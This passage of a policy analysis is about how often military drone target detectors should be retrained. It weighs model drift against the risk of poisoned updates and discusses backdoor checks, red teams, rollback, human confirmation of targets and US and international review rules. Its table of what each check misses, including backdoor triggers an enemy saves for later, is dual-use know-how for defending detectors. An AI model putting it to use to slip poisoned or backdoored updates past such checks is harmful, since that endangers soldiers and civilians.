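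A limited release puts the new model on a few drones for real missions, which tests the whole system, including the compressed file, the camera and the operator's reaction. But the samples are small. About 90 targets per version are enough to notice a fall in detection from 70% to 50%, but noticing a fall to 65% still takes 1,400. The unit also has to assign the new model to crews and sectors at random, because if the best pilots get it first, their skill may hide its faults.

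An enemy with a working backdoor has good reason not to use it during either test, because they gain more by waiting until the model is on every drone. A limited release helps mainly because a fault that is accidental, or that the enemy exploits too early, affects only a few drones, and their crews can reload the old model if they have kept a copy.

### Attacking the whole system

A red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses, can test more than a crew can. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how well an attack would work in military operations.

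According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, DARPA wants its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program to create a model red team with the skills and tools to evaluate autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that are close to fielding. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists data poisoning, physical patches and model theft among the threats.

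The scope of DARPA's SABER programme fits drone detectors well. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and concentrates on systems that recognise or classify things. It also accepts attacks on the surrounding system, such as tampering with the model's software environment. These documents describe plans, so they don't show how well fielded systems resist poisoning.

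If a unit releases a new model every two weeks, a red team probably can't examine each one. It could instead test the retraining process by adding known bad frames to an isolated copy of the training set and seeing which checks catch them. The results would stay useful after the next update if the unit kept the same process.

### The checks by time needed

Except for the ODSCAN figure, the times below are rough estimates based on the invented workloads above. They don't include the time to build the tools.

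| Check | Time per update | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing held-out set | minutes | general loss of accuracy | new camouflage, backdoors |
| Comparison with the old version | under an hour with existing labels | classes or conditions that got worse | small changes in rare classes, faults both versions share |
| Trigger inversion | a few hundred seconds with ODSCAN, plus follow-up of alarms | strong backdoors with patch triggers | weak backdoors, unusual triggers |
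| Weight analysis | minutes to hours, after days of preparation | backdoors like those in its example models | unfamiliar attacks and datasets |
| Stress tests | 8–16 hours for 100 marks | known or suspected triggers | triggers nobody thought to try |
| New test set | about 23 hours of labelling for 1,400 frames | failures on recent footage | backdoors, and poison shared with the training set |
| Parallel running | 24–48 hours, including an hour or two of review | false alarms and new disagreements | vehicles both models miss, triggers the enemy is saving |
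| Vote of separately trained models | several hours of training, plus server time | faults from a few poisoned frames or clips | poison spread across many parts |
| Limited release | a week or more | large failures in real use | small declines, triggers the enemy is saving |

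## How often to retrain

A longer retraining cycle gives people more time to check the data and the model, but crews fly with an older model while they wait. The best interval depends on how fast a model gets worse, how often updates are harmful, and how much damage the harmful ones do. There doesn't seem to be good public data on any of these. Legal duties to retest a changed weapon may also set a minimum interval.

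### What an old model costs

CSIS lists decoys and camouflage first among the obstacles to automatic target recognition. A detector that hasn't been trained on a new decoy or paint scheme can miss a truck carrying ammunition or send a drone to attack a plywood decoy. It can also mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. If villagers near the front started fitting anti-drone nets to their vans, a model whose training footage showed nets only on army trucks might mark the vans as targets.

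Slow updates also make camouflage more worthwhile for the enemy. If Russia repaints its trucks the day after an update, the paint may work for about two weeks against a unit that retrains every two weeks, and for three months against one that retrains quarterly. The paint would affect every drone that still carries the old model, whereas nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a poisoned military model.

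This argument lacks a measured rate of drift. CSIS gives no figure for how much accuracy recognition models lose per week or month, and the nearest published numbers measure other things. According to CSIS, drones can now recognise targets at about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in optimal conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier. Combat conditions therefore roughly halve the range, but these figures don't show how performance changes as a model ages. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, quotes the head of a Ukrainian robotics company as saying that poorly trained do-it-yourself drone kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed. That may show the effects of bad preparation, but not how quickly a good model loses accuracy.

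A unit could measure its own drift by running an old version and a freshly trained one on newly labelled test frames. Suppose a version from January finds 70% of vehicles in January's footage and 64% in footage from ten weeks later, while the fresh version finds 66% in the later footage, perhaps because of fog. Four of the six percentage points lost then come from harder pictures. Drift accounts for the other two, or 0.2 points a week, rather than the 0.6 that the old version's results alone would suggest.

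### What the strike figures measure

CSIS's best-known figure about AI drones measures the effect of autonomous navigation, not of retraining. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, because the drones can steer themselves when jamming cuts the radio link or when the operator lacks skill. CSIS describes this as making strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, although its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. A mission that used to need eight or nine drones often needs only one or two.

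Kirichenko gives a different starting point (30–50%) but a similar result (around 80%), and credits AI in general for the increase. Neither source compares a recently retrained model with an old one, so the figures can't show how much a delayed update would reduce performance.

They do suggest that a unit could update its detector less often and still keep most of this benefit. A drone that only follows a target its operator has locked onto, as the Molniya does, needs no detector for the last stretch of the flight. An outdated detector is a bigger problem for drones that search for targets themselves.

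### A simple model of the interval

The trade-off can be written as a formula. Let T be the number of weeks between updates, v the weeks spent checking each update before release, and d the accuracy points a model loses per week through drift. Let r be the chance that an update is harmful and H the total harm it does, in point-weeks. A faulty model that finds 20 percentage points fewer targets for five weeks does 100 point-weeks of harm. The average loss is then

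L = d(T/2 + v) + rH/T.

The first part is the cost of an old model. A model is already v weeks behind the front when it enters service and T + v weeks behind when the next one replaces it, so on average it is T/2 + v weeks behind. The second part is the cost of bad updates, since there is one update every T weeks and each costs rH on average. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best interval:

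T* = √(2rH/d).

All values below are illustrative. If d is 1, r is 2%, H is 100 and v is 0, the best interval is √4, or two weeks. The average loss is then two points, one from drift and one from bad updates. With 26 updates a year and a 2% chance that each is harmful, there would be about one harmful update every two years.

Suppose a check halves r. If the unit keeps its two-week interval, the average loss falls from 2 to 1.5 points, so the check is worth up to half a week's delay. If the unit also shortens the interval to the optimum of 1.4 weeks, the loss before any delay falls to 1.41 points, and the check is worth a delay of up to 0.59 weeks, about four days. In general, a check that halves the risk is worth a delay of up to 29% of the original best interval.

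Because of the square root, the best interval is not very sensitive to errors in the estimates. If drift is four times as fast, the interval shrinks from two weeks to one. If a bad update does four times as much harm, the interval grows from two weeks to four.

### When waiting doesn't help

The model assumes that each update carries the same risk no matter how much footage goes into it. This is reasonable for engineering mistakes, such as a corrupted file or mixed-up class names, which can happen whenever somebody builds a new version, but less so for poisoning. A unit that waits four weeks collects twice as much enemy-influenced footage as one that waits two, so its update may be twice as likely to contain a successful attack.

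If the risk grows in proportion to the amount of footage, r equals qT, where q is the risk per week of footage. The second part of the formula becomes qTH/T, or qH, which doesn't depend on the interval. The table compares the two assumptions, with q set to 1% so that they match at a two-week interval.

| Interval | Loss from drift | Total loss if each update carries a 2% risk | Total loss if each week of footage carries a 1% risk |
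|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 weeks | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 12 weeks | 6 | 6.2 | 7 |

Under the second assumption, the only benefit of retraining less often is more time to check the footage. A unit that retrains quarterly on unchecked footage has an older model and is just as exposed to poisoning. If an attack needs a certain number of poisoned frames, the unit may even be worse off, because more of them build up between updates.

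A longer check doesn't require a longer interval either. A unit can spend two weeks checking one batch while its crews film the next, and still release a model every two weeks. Each model is then three weeks behind on average instead of one, so it loses two more points at the assumed rate of drift. That is more than the total one-point loss from bad updates in the example, so a check this slow makes sense only if drift is slower or the possible harm is greater.

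Drift can also be sudden, as when the enemy repaints his trucks. Retraining when the model's score drops, instead of on fixed dates, avoids unnecessary updates when little has changed. But it also lets the enemy influence when the unit retrains. He can change his camouflage, wait for the score to fall, and show the drones the vehicles he wants in the next training set. Footage collected after a drop therefore needs more checking than usual, even though that is when commanders most want a new model.

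### Policies between fast and slow

An army can retrain different systems at different intervals. Software that ranks video streams for analysts does little harm if it is wrong for a week, while a detector on a drone that picks its own targets can kill the wrong people. With the earlier values for r and d, an H of 25 for the ranking software gives a best interval of one week, and an H of 1,600 for the detector gives eight weeks. Accuracy points are a poor measure of civilian deaths, so the larger H reflects a decision to treat such errors as much more serious. Using separate intervals works only if the model retrained less often doesn't train on labels produced by the other, since those labels could pass on the other model's faults.

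Another option is to leave the parameters of a well-tested base model unchanged and train a small set of extra ones on footage of the latest camouflage. At the next update, the developer discards the extra parameters and starts again from the same base, so a fault learned from one bad batch can't persist in the parameters. For a detector with 7 million parameters, an addition of 2% is 140,000 parameters, which are easier to send over a poor connection than the whole model. However, a small addition can't adapt the model to some changes, such as a completely different camera. It can also contain a backdoor while it is in use, and the base eventually becomes outdated.

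Delaying footage from new sources reduces accuracy less than delaying the entire update, unless a new source has the only pictures of a new vehicle. Suppose a tenth of the useful new footage comes from new accounts or outside libraries, and accuracy improves in proportion to the footage. At the assumed rate of drift, holding that tenth back for two weeks would lower accuracy by about 0.2 points, compared with two points for holding back all the new footage.

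Staggering updates limits how many drones receive a bad one. If half the drones get each update two weeks late, the average across all the drones falls by one point. In the example, that delay can prevent a loss of at most half a point, and only if crews discover every fault before the second half gets the update. A three-day delay lowers the average by only 0.2 points and could prevent the same loss if the fault appears within three days, but a backdoor that the enemy is saving for an offensive won't appear that soon.

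Rehearsed rollback looks better than any of these on the same numbers. The 100 point-weeks of harm came from a 20-point fault that lasted five weeks. If the unit can find the fault and reload the previous version within one week, the harm falls to 20 point-weeks. With updates every two weeks, that cuts the average loss from 2 points to 1.2, while a check that halves the risk cuts it only to 1.5.

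Most of that week would probably go into noticing the fault, but replacing the faulty version also takes time. At five minutes per drone, reloading 200 drones takes almost 17 hours, assuming the unit knows which version each one carries and still has the old file. A drill would show whether it does. The unit also has to decide in advance who can order a rollback and which version to trust. Rolling back also brings back old weaknesses. Going back two versions loses about four points at the assumed rate of drift, which is still much better than keeping a 20-point fault.

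### What an operator can catch

Having a person confirm targets gives some protection however often the model is retrained, because that person can refuse a target the model has wrongly marked. Some Ukrainian drone crews want to keep this check. One pilot told Kirichenko that AI should help with targeting only after a human has identified the threat, and a soldier from another brigade warned against trusting algorithms with human lives.

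Operators who check the detector's boxes can reject a decoy or a civilian van, but they won't see a box around a tank that the detector has learned to ignore. They have to notice the tank in the raw video, which is the work the detector was supposed to save them. They may also approve false targets. If they accepted wrong suggestions as often as the median expert in the text-labelling experiment, they would approve 17 of every 100 false targets, though operators in combat may do better or worse.

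Jamming can also remove the operator from the decision by cutting his video link, and armies may want him to do less. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, which predicts a shift from systems where humans initiate actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that shift happens, a person would have to stop a bad strike already under way instead of declining to start it, and would have less time to notice a fault in the latest update.

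### What US rules require after a model changes

The US has the most detailed public rules on changed models. They don't bind Ukraine, but they apply to weapons the US military buys, including any that companies train on Ukrainian footage. The main one is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September 2026 and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and no new text appears to be public. The January 2023 version is therefore the one to compare with a two-week retraining cycle.

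The directive covers semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must check that any further change hasn't degraded critical safety features. They should use automated tools whenever feasible. If the change gives the weapon a new operating state, that state needs its own tests, and some changes may require operational tests of the whole system.

Automated tests on stored images fit into two weeks, but new field trials of a whole weapon probably don't. Keeping the old model doesn't remove the duty to test, because the directive also requires monitoring for changes in the operational environment that call for more tests. A new decoy could be such a change. For a weapon that needs senior approval, developers also have to show before fielding that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Rehearsing a rollback would be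 one way to show this.

How well the Pentagon follows its own monitoring policies is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but a team that doesn't monitor a fielded model can't know when to retest it or roll it back.

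The bigger obstacle to fast updates is the senior review. Three high-ranking officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before fielding. A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially enough to fall outside the original approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially" or set a deadline for the review. Retraining a detector to recognise the same trucks in new paint might stay within an approval that anticipated such updates. Adding a new class of target is more likely to fall outside it.

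Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, don't need the senior review. A type of tank doesn't count as a specific group, so a drone sent to find and attack any tank of that type is autonomous. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius, a drone that could carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly needs an operator's consent before it attacks. Whether an operator must confirm attacks therefore affects whether an update needs senior approval, even though an operator can't catch every fault the update might contain. A weapon that can switch into an autonomous mode generally needs the review.

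The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover a detector that only marks targets on an analyst's screen. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Classifying it that way would extend retesting requirements to some battle-management models.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing. Congress requires notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

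Some senators worry that the pending update will weaken the rules. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding and shortened testing. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would put review and verification requirements into law, but it is still a bill and creates no duties yet.

### Legal review and a two-week cycle

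The American directive requires a legal review when the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, but it sets no time limit. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems directs that lawyers should finish within ten days of getting the information they need. It also allows the services to repeat a safety review only if a material change creates new risk, and requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November, so these terms may have changed.

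Ten days of legal review would leave four days of a two-week cycle for all the work that must come first. The memo covers only counter-drone systems, such as interceptors. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, doesn't specify whether a retrained model counts as a material change.

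Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine, Britain and Denmark are parties to the protocol, but the United States is not. Article 36 sets no deadline and doesn't mention software updates, so states have to decide when a retrained model makes a weapon new.

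An update can change how well a weapon distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones without anyone changing its specification, and an attacker could cause this deliberately by poisoning the training data. It would be hard to argue that every new set of parameters creates a new weapon, but lawyers could approve the retraining process in advance and set limits for each update, such as a maximum false-alarm rate on civilian vehicles. An update that exceeded a limit, added a class of target or removed human confirmation would go back to the lawyers. Testing a 1% limit takes about 300 independent pictures of civilian vehicles with no false alarms, which is feasible within two weeks if the pictures already exist.

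| Duty | When a retrained model triggers it | Does it fit into two weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| US testing after changes | any change to the weapon | yes for automated tests, probably not for new field trials |
| US senior review | a substantial change outside the earlier approval | unlikely |
| US legal review | a modification of the weapon | possibly, if the ten-day target applies |
| Article 36 review | when the change amounts to a new weapon, means or method | yes if lawyers have approved the process and its limits |

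Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy, according to CSIS, so it has no obvious counterpart to the American senior review. It is bringing AI modules into official service in line with NATO standards, but it is unclear whether a module needs new approval after its model changes. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI include testing and assurance throughout a system's life but set no interval. The British–Ukrainian declaration doesn't settle who retests a shared model or whether Ukraine can field an update before Britain has finished checking it.
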